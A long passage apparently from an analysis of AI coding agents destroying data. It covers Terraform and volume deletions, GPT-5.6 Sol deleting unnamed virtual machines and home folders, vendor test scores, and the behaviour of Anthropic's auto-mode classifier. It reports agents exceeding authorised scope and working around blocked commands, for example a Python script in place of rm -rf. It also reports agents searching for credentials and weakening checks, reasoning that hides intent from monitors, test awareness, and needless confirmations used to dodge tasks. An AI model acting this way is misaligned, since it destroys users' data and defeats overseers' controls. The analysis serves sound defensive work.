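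Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but it couldn't have destroyed the platform by itself. If the new state file had still been in place, `terraform destroy` would have deleted only the resources Terraform had just created. Once Claude had unpacked the archive, the same command applied to production. Similarly, the effect of `rm -r *` depends on the shell's current folder, and this case too is closer to a wrong path than to a misread request.

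Grigorev writes that he relied too heavily on the agent to run Terraform, and he told Rootly that he didn't think Claude was to blame. He regrets mentioning the archive before checking that the cleanup had finished. He had turned off Claude's permission checks, and he saw the final command and didn't stop it. Still, his verdict seems generous to Claude. He had asked to see a list before anything was deleted, and Claude switched from deleting listed items to deleting a whole container whose contents it had just changed. Grigorev says he would never have unpacked the production state into that folder and then run the command if he had been working by hand.

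He wasn't worried at first, because AWS made a backup every night. But the backups had been deleted along with the database. AWS support found a copy that he couldn't see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. To get a quick response, he had to buy a support plan that added about 10% to his bill.

He then made several changes:

- He turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS.
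- He moved the state file to online storage, so that a new laptop can't start with an empty one, and gave the second website its own Terraform project.
- A nightly job now exports the database to storage that Terraform doesn't manage. Another restores the latest AWS backup into a new database and runs a small query to check that it works.
- Agents no longer run Terraform commands. Grigorev reads each plan and runs it himself.

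He kept everything in one AWS account, because separate accounts seemed too much work for one person. For anything more serious, he recommends giving the agent no access to production. He doubts that blocking particular commands is enough, and repeats a story from social media in which Codex, stopped from running `rm -rf`, wrote a Python script that did the same thing. That isolation can be hard to achieve, as in the PocketOS case, where the agent was working in staging but a forgotten token gave it access to production.

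### Backups inside the container

Hosted databases can have the same weakness as the shop project's `.git` folder, but it's harder to see because the backups appear on a separate page of the website. Even Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, didn't know that deleting his database would delete its snapshots.

Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* says that volume backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against deletion of the volume. To protect against deletion, it recommends regular exports to separate storage. Its example creates that storage in the same Railway project, even though the exports are meant to survive the project's deletion. Storage with another provider, which the guide mentions as an alternative, avoids this problem.

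Some providers have changed their defaults. At ScyllaDB, a database company, deleting a cluster of database servers used to delete all of its nightly backups. The company now keeps them for one day by default, and customers can choose a different period of up to 60 days. One day is enough if someone notices the deletion immediately, but a deletion late on a Friday could easily go unnoticed for longer.

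PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both recovered their data from a hidden copy held by a provider, but users can't count on such a copy existing. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026; the title begins "The database is destroyed. I am to blame") describes a July case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. This is a single brief report, but it involves a newer model than the PocketOS case and much the same confusion.

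### Checking the contents before the call

The container's name would not have warned anyone in any of these cases. `3d2c42fb` could be a test volume or hold the data a company's entire business depends on, and `terraform destroy` looks the same whichever state file is in the folder. Asking the user to approve the exact text of the command would have added very little protection.

In both cases, listing the contents first would have shown that the deletion included production data. The API the agent used to delete PocketOS's volume can also list a project's volumes, the environments they belong to and their backups, and the agent already had a token that gave it access. If it had looked up the volume first, it would have found a production environment where it expected only staging. In Grigorev's case, the old state file listed the live database. Terraform normally prints what it is about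 to destroy and waits for the user to type "yes", but his timeline describes the command as auto-approved, which skips the wait.

A list had already helped him that evening. He stopped the first Terraform run because it was creating about a hundred resources and he expected five or six. He didn't need to recognise each one to see that the number was wrong. An agent could make the same comparison before a deletion by estimating how many items it should delete and stopping if the container holds far more.

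The list has to be current, though. The one Grigorev asked for covered the duplicates, and it did not show what `terraform destroy` would delete once the old state file had replaced the new one. The list also has to be detailed enough. The two volumes in antjanlaban's case were attached at the same location, `/var/lib/postgresql/data`, so a list of volumes and their locations would have made them look interchangeable. Telling them apart required checking how much data each one held or looking at the files in both.

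## Training models to avoid destructive actions, 2025 to 2026

The agents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club could have looked at what they were about to delete, but neither did. One remedy is to train the model to be more careful. OpenAI has done this with its coding models since at least 2025 and has published test scores for several of them. The scores rose until the spring of 2026, but the tests mostly cover a different mistake from the ones that erase whole drives.

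### "Clean the folder" and the simulated user

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report on a coding model released that February, warns that simple instructions like "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can hide dangerous operations. Its examples are `rm -rf` and three Git commands. `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes. `git push --force` can overwrite other people's work in a shared copy of a project. `git clean -xfd` deletes everything in the current folder that Git doesn't track, including files the user has told Git to ignore.

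For the shop project, `git clean -xfd` could be the worst of these. The owner may well have told Git to ignore the photographs because they take up so much space. An agent that ran the command in the shop folder would then delete all 2,300 of them and leave the source code, which Git could have restored anyway. The same command would do no harm in the cache folder.

The February warning repeats the wording of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which also describes the training meant to address the problem. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. For example, an agent may be rewriting the shop's checkout page when the owner corrects a price in the same file. The file no longer matches what the agent expects, so its next edit fails. The agent can restore the file from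 Git with one command, but doing so also erases the owner's correction.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex not to revert edits that a user makes while the model is working. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward for doing well. A simulated user made conflicting edits during the tasks, and the model received a reward if it left them in place. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also added instructions to Codex's command-line program telling the model to check with the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

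This training is much narrower than the warning. It teaches a model to keep the user's recent edits out of $P$, the set of items it plans to delete or overwrite. A model could learn that perfectly and still delete the photographs, which were there before the task began and nobody had edited. As OpenAI describes it, the training doesn't teach a model to choose between emptying a folder and removing it, or to check that a command will act on the right path.

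### What a score of 0.88 measures

OpenAI tests whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. The table also includes a harder test, in which the model must clean up after itself. The newer figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, *GPT-5.5 System Card* and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (all 2026). Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Cleanup: user's work preserved | Cleanup: own work perfectly undone |
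|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90, later 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | – | – |

thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, welcomes the rise to 0.88 but points out that it still leaves 12% of cases in which the model doesn't avoid a destructive action. This assumes that the score is the share of test runs a model passes, which seems likely, although OpenAI doesn't define it. It certainly doesn't mean that 12% of ordinary sessions end in a loss. According to the GPT-5.6 card, the test adversarially injects user changes and data into the workspace, so every run contains a trap, and most working sessions don't.

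The score may also count overwriting one line of the user's code and deleting a whole folder of it as the same failure. It doesn't show whether the model finished the job, so a model that did nothing would presumably get full marks. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added a combined score for completing the task correctly without overwriting anything the model shouldn't. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both got 0.44 on these difficult tasks. GPT-5.5 therefore failed the task in about half of the runs in which it left the user's data alone.

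It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from training. GPT-5.2-Codex was trained with the simulated user and scored only 0.01 more than the model before it. The addendum doesn't say whether the earlier model had the same training, so the small gain doesn't show that the training failed. The large jump came with GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI also introduced the extra instructions. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says it evaluated and deployed earlier models with additional cautious prompting and trained GPT-5.6 to do without it. Some of the 0.88 may therefore be due to the prompt.

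If so, the drop to 0.83 isn't entirely bad news, because a trained habit remains even when a harness cuts an instruction from the model's context during a long session. The smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, scored 0.81 and 0.73. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little, since GPT-5.5's score went from 0.90 to 0.88 when OpenAI retested it for the later card.

### Cleaning up after a long task

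The cleanup test is closer to the requests in this field's accident reports. The agent works for a long time in a workspace where a simulated user is also making changes, then has to undo its own changes and leave the user's in place. Nobody labels the user's changes, so the agent has to keep track of its own. People make such requests with phrases like "delete the files you created".

GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 0.88 on the other test, scored 0.08 here for preserving the user's work and 0.01 for undoing its own work perfectly. Both scores were lower than those of GPT-5.2-Codex, which it had clearly beaten on the other test. Undoing hours of changes is much harder than leaving a single conflicting edit alone. OpenAI doesn't describe individual failures, but one plausible cause is that the quickest way to undo the changes is to restore the whole folder to its earlier state, which treats everything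 new in it as the agent's work.

OpenAI then trained its models on this kind of cleanup. GPT-5.4 Thinking preserved the user's work far more often than its predecessors but rarely undid all of its own. GPT-5.5 kept that gain and was much better at undoing its own work, with that score rising from 0.18 to 0.52. The training and the test were similar, so some of the improvement probably comes from practice at this particular kind of task. If these scores are shares of runs, GPT-5.5 still damaged the user's work in 43% of them.

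### Three virtual machines the user didn't name

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it warned in the system card that the new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions nobody had asked for, though it described the absolute rates as low. OpenAI had already included this warning in a preview edition of the card.

In one example from OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's use of Sol, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names in the part of the system where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It stopped processes running on them and forcibly removed worktrees. Later it acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped after the user objected.

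The user's request was unambiguous. In the earlier notation, $U$ was machines 1 to 3, while $P$ and $C$ were machines 5 to 7, so $U$ shared no machines with $P$ or $C$. This is a wrong referent, caused by a failed lookup. A missing name usually means that somebody has already deleted the item or that the agent is looking in the wrong place, but Sol treated it as an obstacle to finishing the job.

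OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to complete the task and to reading instructions too permissively. The model treats an action as allowed unless the user has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it. Under that reading, "delete machines 1, 2 and 3" doesn't protect machine 5, although most people would expect a deletion to spare whatever they didn't name.

Before releasing Sol, OpenAI simulated its use inside the company to find out how common this was. It cut off records of real coding sessions partway and had GPT-5.5 and Sol each continue from the same point. Another model imitated the tools' responses, so nothing real could be damaged. A monitor read each model's reasoning and graded its behaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 is misbehaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. One of OpenAI's examples is deleting data from cloud storage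 without asking for approval. Sol reached severity 3 more often than GPT-5.5.

OpenAI suspects that part of the reason was Sol's greater persistence at its highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI's staff use a lot. Instructions that stress persistence could strengthen the effect. OpenAI advises users to supervise the model when it works as a coding agent, particularly over long sessions. This is reasonable but hard to follow, since people mostly give an agent a long task so that they can do something else.

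### The GPT-5.6 Sol deletions

Users soon reported losing data. According to *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Accidentally Deletes User Files*, the technology investor Matt Shumer said on X that the model had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.6 could occasionally delete local files and databases.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI said the model had accidentally deleted users' home folders in a handful of cases. The users had turned on Full Access mode, which lets the model run without its usual sandbox. The model tried to redefine `$HOME`, the variable that holds the home folder's location, as a temporary directory, but deleted the real home folder. OpenAI called this an "honest mistake" by the model.

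Many programs keep their settings in the home folder, so a developer who wants to test one with no settings can point `$HOME` at an empty temporary folder and delete that folder afterwards. The two lines below, which aren't from any of the reported cases, show how this can go wrong.

```
export HOME=/tmp/test-home
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

If both lines run in the same shell, they delete the temporary folder. But some harnesses start a new shell for every tool call. If the lines run in separate calls, `$HOME` is back to its usual value when the deletion runs, and the command deletes the user's home folder.

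Neither `:?` nor `--preserve-root` would catch this, because `$HOME` is almost never empty and the home folder isn't the top of the file system. Writing out the temporary folder's full path in the deletion command would be much safer, because the command would then target the same folder even if the redefinition failed.

According to OpenAI, the deletions happened because the commands used the wrong path. The model meant to delete a temporary folder ($P$), which it was allowed to delete, but the command targeted the home folder ($C$). In the virtual machine case, by contrast, the model deleted what it had decided to delete. A variable with the wrong value is a separate problem from an overeager model, though The Decoder links the deletions to the warning in the system card, and the timing makes that link natural. A model that never went beyond the user's intent could still have made the `$HOME`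 mistake. OpenAI's avoidance test might not reveal this mistake either, since it concerns changes the user makes in the workspace.

OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) instead attributes the losses to the model misinterpreting users' instructions and permissions. As in the PocketOS case, the summary is AI-generated, and OpenAI's more specific explanation is more convincing, though it may not cover every loss. Developers also reported losing entire operational databases, which deleting a home folder would explain only if the databases were stored there. OpenAI also has an interest in describing the losses as accidents.

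The first remedies mostly limited what a faulty command could reach. OpenAI said it was updating its developer documentation, steering users towards safer permission modes and adding safeguards. The permission mode probably matters most. According to the GPT-5.3-Codex card, Codex's sandbox restricts file edits to the current workspace by default. A command to delete the home folder would then fail, whether it came from a misread request or a bad variable. The sandbox doesn't protect files inside the workspace, so it still matters whether the model avoids destructive commands there.

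### Whether instructions to ask first help

Sol could have asked about the missing virtual machines. OpenAI gives its models a confirmation policy, which specifies when they must pause for the user's approval, and tests whether they follow it when operating a computer. On the general part of that test, all seven models from GPT-5.2 Thinking to GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.91 and 0.94, and Sol scored 0.93. A model can evidently follow such a policy well and still fail to ask when an unexpected situation calls for it.

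OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has better evidence on whether such a policy prevents damage. OpenAI tested four models, with and without the confirmation policy, on tasks in realistic workplace applications such as email and project management. It designed the tasks to make mistakes easy, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely.

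| Model | Destructive actions, no policy | Destructive actions, with policy | All unwanted outcomes, no policy | All unwanted outcomes, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.4% | 0.0% | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.4% | 0.0% | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

For the three GPT-5.6 models, the policy eliminated every observed destructive action and more than half of all unwanted outcomes, which also include unauthorised purchases and leaked data. Astra had little room to improve. OpenAI doesn't report how often each model asked for confirmation, so the policy may have worked partly by making the models generally more cautious. The applications were also very different from a command line. A confirmation policy wouldn't have prevented the `$HOME` mistake unless the question had shown the resolved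 path.

Agents can also ask for confirmation when they don't need it. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI describes a test environment for agents that ask for permission as a way to avoid a task they could carry out. In the GPT-5.4 card, it lists unnecessary confirmations among the deceptive behaviours it looks for. Models therefore have to work out which requests are unclear. "Empty the cache folder" needs no question about whether to keep the folder, but "delete the cache" may well need one. A model that learns only to ask less will mishandle the second request.

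A test in a very different field, health conversations, hints at this. GPT-5.4 sought context much less than GPT-5.2 did. OpenAI found that this made its answers more precise when it already had enough information, but that the model was worse at seeking context when something might be missing.

An agent may also ask for permission and then act without waiting for the answer, in which case asking would not protect against an unwanted deletion. The Astra card reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Astra in simulated security challenges. The model could apparently reach the internet, although targets there were outside the scope of the task. Astra often tried to get the user's permission for certain actions (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages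 as automated.

UK AISI also varied the wording of the task. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the task didn't mention whether internet access was in scope, but in only 2 of 500 when the task ruled it out more explicitly. These were simulated attacks rather than deletions, and Astra often considered the possibility that the environment was fake. Still, the size of the drop suggests that users shouldn't rely on a model to infer a limit they could state in a few seconds, as in "Empty the cache folder, keep the folder itself, and don't touch anything outside it."

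### Newer figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI repeated its simulation of internal use to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 coding tasks. The monitor raised 73 flags at severity 3 or above for Sol and 34 for Astra, or about one in 740 tasks and one in 1,600. Each model wrote only the next turn of a task, so the rate over a long session could be higher. OpenAI also cautions that use inside the company differs from use outside it.

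The flags cover all kinds of serious misbehaviour, and OpenAI doesn't give a separate count for deletions. The four Astra cases it describes involve taking a secret credential from a running service, weakening a check on new releases, bypassing an application's access controls, and giving an automated helper too many permissions. None of these is a deletion, but some could lead to one, as a stray token did at PocketOS. The monitor also flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

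Another test in the Astra card measures how models respond to barriers such as an "access denied" error. This matters because older safeguards such as `rmdir` and deletion protection work by producing an error. OpenAI placed the models in working environments just after they had met a barrier and recorded whether they looked for a way around it. Sol did so in 64% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without its other protections. Even so, at Astra's rate, an error message alone would fail to stop the agent about one time in five.

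OpenAI's monitors may also be less able to detect what newer models intend. Sol's written reasoning was unusually good evidence of $P$, because it described planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5's. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to include incriminating information. This probably matters little for an obviously destructive command, which OpenAI says a monitor can often recognise from the action alone. A `$HOME` mistake would look innocent in any model's reasoning, since the plan is only to remove a temporary folder.

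Some of Astra's improvement could come from recognising that it was in a test. Its reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity 3 flags than Sol. Test awareness therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference, although a model can recognise a possible test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

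## From asking the user to asking a classifier

Training reduces the number of bad deletions an agent proposes, but some still reach the harness, which can hold a command until someone approves it. At first, the user gave that approval. During 2026, Anthropic moved most of these decisions in Claude Code to an action classifier, a second model that judges each proposed tool call and either lets it run or blocks it. The evidence for this change is fairly good for plainly dangerous commands but weaker when the user's request could mean two things.

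### What six harnesses check by default

Claude Code used to ask the user before doing almost anything. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes it as read-only by default, requiring explicit approval for edits and commands. A comparison by Zhong and colleagues shows that other harnesses asked less.

| Harness | Edits inside the project | Files outside the project | Default rules for shell commands | Sandbox |
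|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | About 150 | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses writing | 120 | On, but the user can waive it |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | 75 | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | None | On, but the user can waive it |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Refuses | 122 | Optional |

The columns on edits and outside files apply only to a harness's built-in tools, but agents mostly delete through the shell. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, a policy on the built-in tools gave no protection because the agent used the shell. Some of those agents ran `rm` after the harness blocked a deletion by its own tool. Shell rules match the text of a command, so a rule against `rm` doesn't stop `find -delete` or a line of Python that removes the same files.

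A sandbox limits which files a command can reach, whatever its wording. But it also blocks legitimate work, such as builds that need files outside it, and the harness then offers to rerun the command without the sandbox. Users who see this offer often tend to turn the sandbox off.

Claude Code's defaults have changed since that comparison. Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, states that interactive sessions in a terminal or in VS Code now start in auto mode, where the classifier reviews commands instead of the user. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) found the same on every plan in a check on 12 November 2026. Unattended runs still start in Manual mode, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

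Codex has an automatic reviewer too, but Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that with the default sandbox it reviews only requests that leave the workspace. It wouldn't review a command that deleted the shop's photographs from inside the shop folder. The other four rows describe the versions that Zhong and colleagues examined, and harness defaults change often.

A setting can also permit more than its name suggests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's acceptEdits mode runs commands including `rm` and `rmdir` inside the working folder without asking. A shop owner who chose this mode to avoid approving every code change could lose the photos folder without seeing a prompt.

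### Why the text of a command hides its scope

An approval prompt usually shows the command the agent wants to run, with any variables and wildcards still unresolved. For some commands, the prompt shows even less of what will be deleted. Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to remove the build files and compile the program again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which is an ordinary way to do this. The project's Makefile determines what `make clean` deletes. The user sees the same prompt whether the command deletes only the build folder, as it does in one workspace, or the source code and the Git history, as it does in another.

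Long commands can be just as hard to judge. Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in one file. It proposed a small script on a single line that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word with `sed -i` and then searched for the result. The permission prompt also had an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, which edits files in place. A user who chose that option for this one-word change would no longer have been asked about much larger edits either.

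User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had let actions run without review, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. A few reports fall into both groups. A prompt would not necessarily have prevented the harm in the 80 cases, because some of those users would have approved the command anyway.

### How people answer prompts

Approval fatigue is the habit of accepting permission prompts without reading them after seeing many harmless ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August.

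Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but the same users reject only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people engage much more with a question about what the agent is going to do than with a line of code. The gap is a better sign that people have stopped reading than a high approval rate is, since most commands are probably safe. But fatigue doesn't explain the whole gap, because plans are easier to disagree with and rejecting one is a normal way to revise it.

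Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62% of users had used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Such permissions can stay in effect after the task they were meant for. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

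### How auto mode decides

Anthropic first released auto mode as an opt-in research preview, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced for Team customers. A proposed action goes through these steps:

1. The harness lets read-only actions and file edits inside the project go ahead.
2. Almost everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the classifier. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
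3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the output because it might contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, the classifier often can't check facts. In the shop's case, it would receive "empty the cache folder" and the command `rm -r cache/*`, but not the listing that showed what was in the folder.

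Two examples that Anthropic adapted from its own incidents for the March post involve requests with unclear scope. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work in a Git project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. GPT-5.6 Sol made much the same mistake with the virtual machines. Auto mode is meant to block both the branch and job deletions, because the users hadn't named those targets.

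Anthropic's current list of actions blocked by default also covers the kinds of actions involved in earlier accidents. It includes `terraform destroy`, which deleted the DataTalks.Club platform, and deleting a stored resource that Claude didn't create and the user didn't name, as happened with the PocketOS volume. Neither agent was running under these rules.

Some of the rules deal with wrong paths. If a command forcibly deletes a folder named by a variable, and the conversation doesn't show the variable getting a value, the classifier blocks it until the agent writes out the full path or the user names it. This rule alone might not stop the `$HOME` mistake, because the conversation would show the variable getting a value, but in a different shell.

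A separate check covers what Anthropic calls critical paths, such as the top of the file system, the home folder, a whole Windows drive and the working folder. By default, the classifier doesn't decide whether to delete these. In a terminal, auto mode asks the user and refuses the deletion if nobody answers within two minutes, so the user still decides about the largest containers. The harness also stops a command if the shell might interpret it differently from the way the harness did. This kind of mismatch is how the quotation marks between two Windows shells caused so much damage. The critical-path check recognises only `rm` and `rmdir` (Windows deletion commands have separate checks), and Anthropic warns that it can miss some cases.

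In the March results, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, and it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let Claude overwrite the shared history.

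### 143 dangerous commands against 937

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Its main evidence was a study of 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, though approving it had no effect.

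The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, and the classifier blocked 937. The testers also got worse as the session went on. The table shows how many of every 1,000 dangerous commands would get through at these blocking rates, with the March result for comparison.

| Reviewer | Commands | Blocked | Let through per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers, all sessions | Planted | 13.6% | 864 |
| Testers, early in a session | Planted | About 17% | About 830 |
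| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | Planted | About 5% | About 950 |
| Classifier | Planted | 89% | 110 |
| Classifier in March | Real overreach | 83% | 170 |

These are rates per 1,000 dangerous commands. Most commands aren't dangerous, so they don't say how often an ordinary session ends in a loss.

The classifier's 89% and 83% are compatible. In the March test, 17% of 52 is only about nine misses, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%, a range that includes the 11% in the later study. Anthropic also changed the classifier between the tests, for instance by showing it whether a project has unsaved work before a command that could discard it.

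The kind of command probably matters more. A planted command had no particular connection with what the tester had asked for, so the classifier had little to mistake for permission. Real overreach starts from a real request, and in March the classifier usually failed by misjudging permission. An accidental deletion tends to follow a request to delete something, so 83% is the more relevant figure for those cases, despite the smaller sample.

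The study shows that adding the old prompt on top of the classifier would achieve very little, because testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. An agent that works longer without interruption will propose more commands, but the number of dangerous ones would have to rise almost eightfold before the classifier let through more than the average tester did.

The 13.6% rate may not hold for all users. Anthropic designed the study, and it benefits when customers leave agents running for longer. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, whereas the owner of 2,300 irreplaceable photographs might look harder at a command that mentions them. But the users who approve 97% of prompts are mostly working on real projects, so the testers' inattention isn't purely a result of the test. A person who reads every command carefully could still do better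 than the classifier. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for such people, and in August it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the study only weakly, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work, and because the figures cover only flagged sessions.

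### What only the user knows

Suppose the shop owner types "delete the cache" and the agent proposes `rm -r cache`. The owner wanted to keep the folder, because the website can't create it. The classifier receives the same three words as the agent, and the command matches them, so the classifier would probably allow it. A better classifier might look for code that depends on the folder, but it couldn't determine what the owner meant if nothing in the project showed it.

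A classifier can compare the command's likely effect, $C$, with the user's words, which sometimes exposes a wrong path. But it can't observe $U$, the items the user wants deleted. The user knows $U$ but will usually have trouble working out $C$ from a line of shell code. It therefore makes sense to ask the user what they meant and let software check the paths.

According to Anthropic, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although Claude still asks if the user's instructions clearly rely on it. Auto mode therefore removes permission prompts, which people were answering badly, but also discourages questions about what the user meant, which only the user can answer. This is reasonable when a choice is easy to undo, but not when a command for a permanent deletion has two plausible readings.

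Users can make up for some of this by being specific. To get a blocked action allowed, the user has to name both the action and its target; "you can force-push" isn't enough without the branch. A limit such as "don't delete anything outside the cache folder" makes the classifier block actions that violate it, even ones it would normally allow. But the classifier finds that limit by rereading the conversation, and the harness may have removed it while shortening a long session. For a lasting guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the harness stores separately.

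### How "no need to ask" becomes a standing rule

Users who tire of questions may tell the agent to stop asking. That can be sensible for one small job, but many agents now keep notes about the user from one session to the next. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such a remark ends up in the notes.

Each model got 20 small chores, such as deleting an old to-do file or emptying a scratch folder. When the agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied with one of six variants of "just do it, you don't need to confirm with me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. Running every chore with every reply gave 120 sessions per model.

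In a new session, the harness loaded one of these notes and gave the agent a much more serious task. In 200 tasks, the agent could message the user and should have, because inspecting the surroundings would reveal a problem. In some, the agent had to do a personal chore on something that also held an irreplaceable item. The system prompt, which sets the session's standing instructions, told the agent to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted. The table shows how often each model went ahead without asking.

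| Model | Everyday tasks, no notes | Everyday tasks, with a note | Coding tasks, no notes | Coding tasks, with a note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 79.0% | 0.6% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 57.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 39.1% | 5.5% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 16.1% | 1.3% | 15.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 4.8% | 0.4% | 5.0% |

Much of the problem came from the notes. One by Sonnet 4.6 read "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions (e.g., deletions)". A judge model compared 599 notes with what the user had said and rated 93% of them as broader. Asking models to write narrower notes might not be enough, because notes that the judge rated fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions in 79% of cases, compared with 86% for the broadest. Giving the agent the full record of the earlier session instead of a note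 also raised the rate of unsafe actions for every model, though usually by less than a note did.

In another 100 tasks, no user was available, but the agent could run an optional check that would reveal the problem, such as a trial run against the real data. Notes made Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skip these checks much more often too. For deletion, a trial run is one of the few ways to discover a wrong path. A user who says "don't ask me" about an empty scratch folder hasn't said whether the agent should check its own work.

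Liang and colleagues built the tasks to provoke the failure, simulated all the consequences and loaded the note automatically every time, so the percentages don't estimate how often the failure happens in normal use. Five of the six models they tested are Claude models. The sixth, GPT-5.6, wrote narrower notes, only 15% of which stated a standing rule, but they still made it act unsafely more often. The newer and larger models in the table did much better, so the effect may keep shrinking.

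The harness enforces some prompts, such as those for critical paths, whether or not the agent chooses to ask, so a note can't switch them off. A classifier could also help. Anthropic's treats an approval as covering one action unless the user has clearly made it a standing one. But it also reads CLAUDE.md, where users keep lasting instructions for Claude. If a note like the one above were saved there, the classifier might treat it as a standing approval.

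### What a useful confirmation would show

For "empty the cache folder", a confirmation that people could judge at a glance might look like this:

```
Empty folder:   /home/maria/shop/cache
Will delete:    813 files and 1 subfolder
Will keep:      the cache folder, with its permissions
Recovery:       no backup or Git copy found
```

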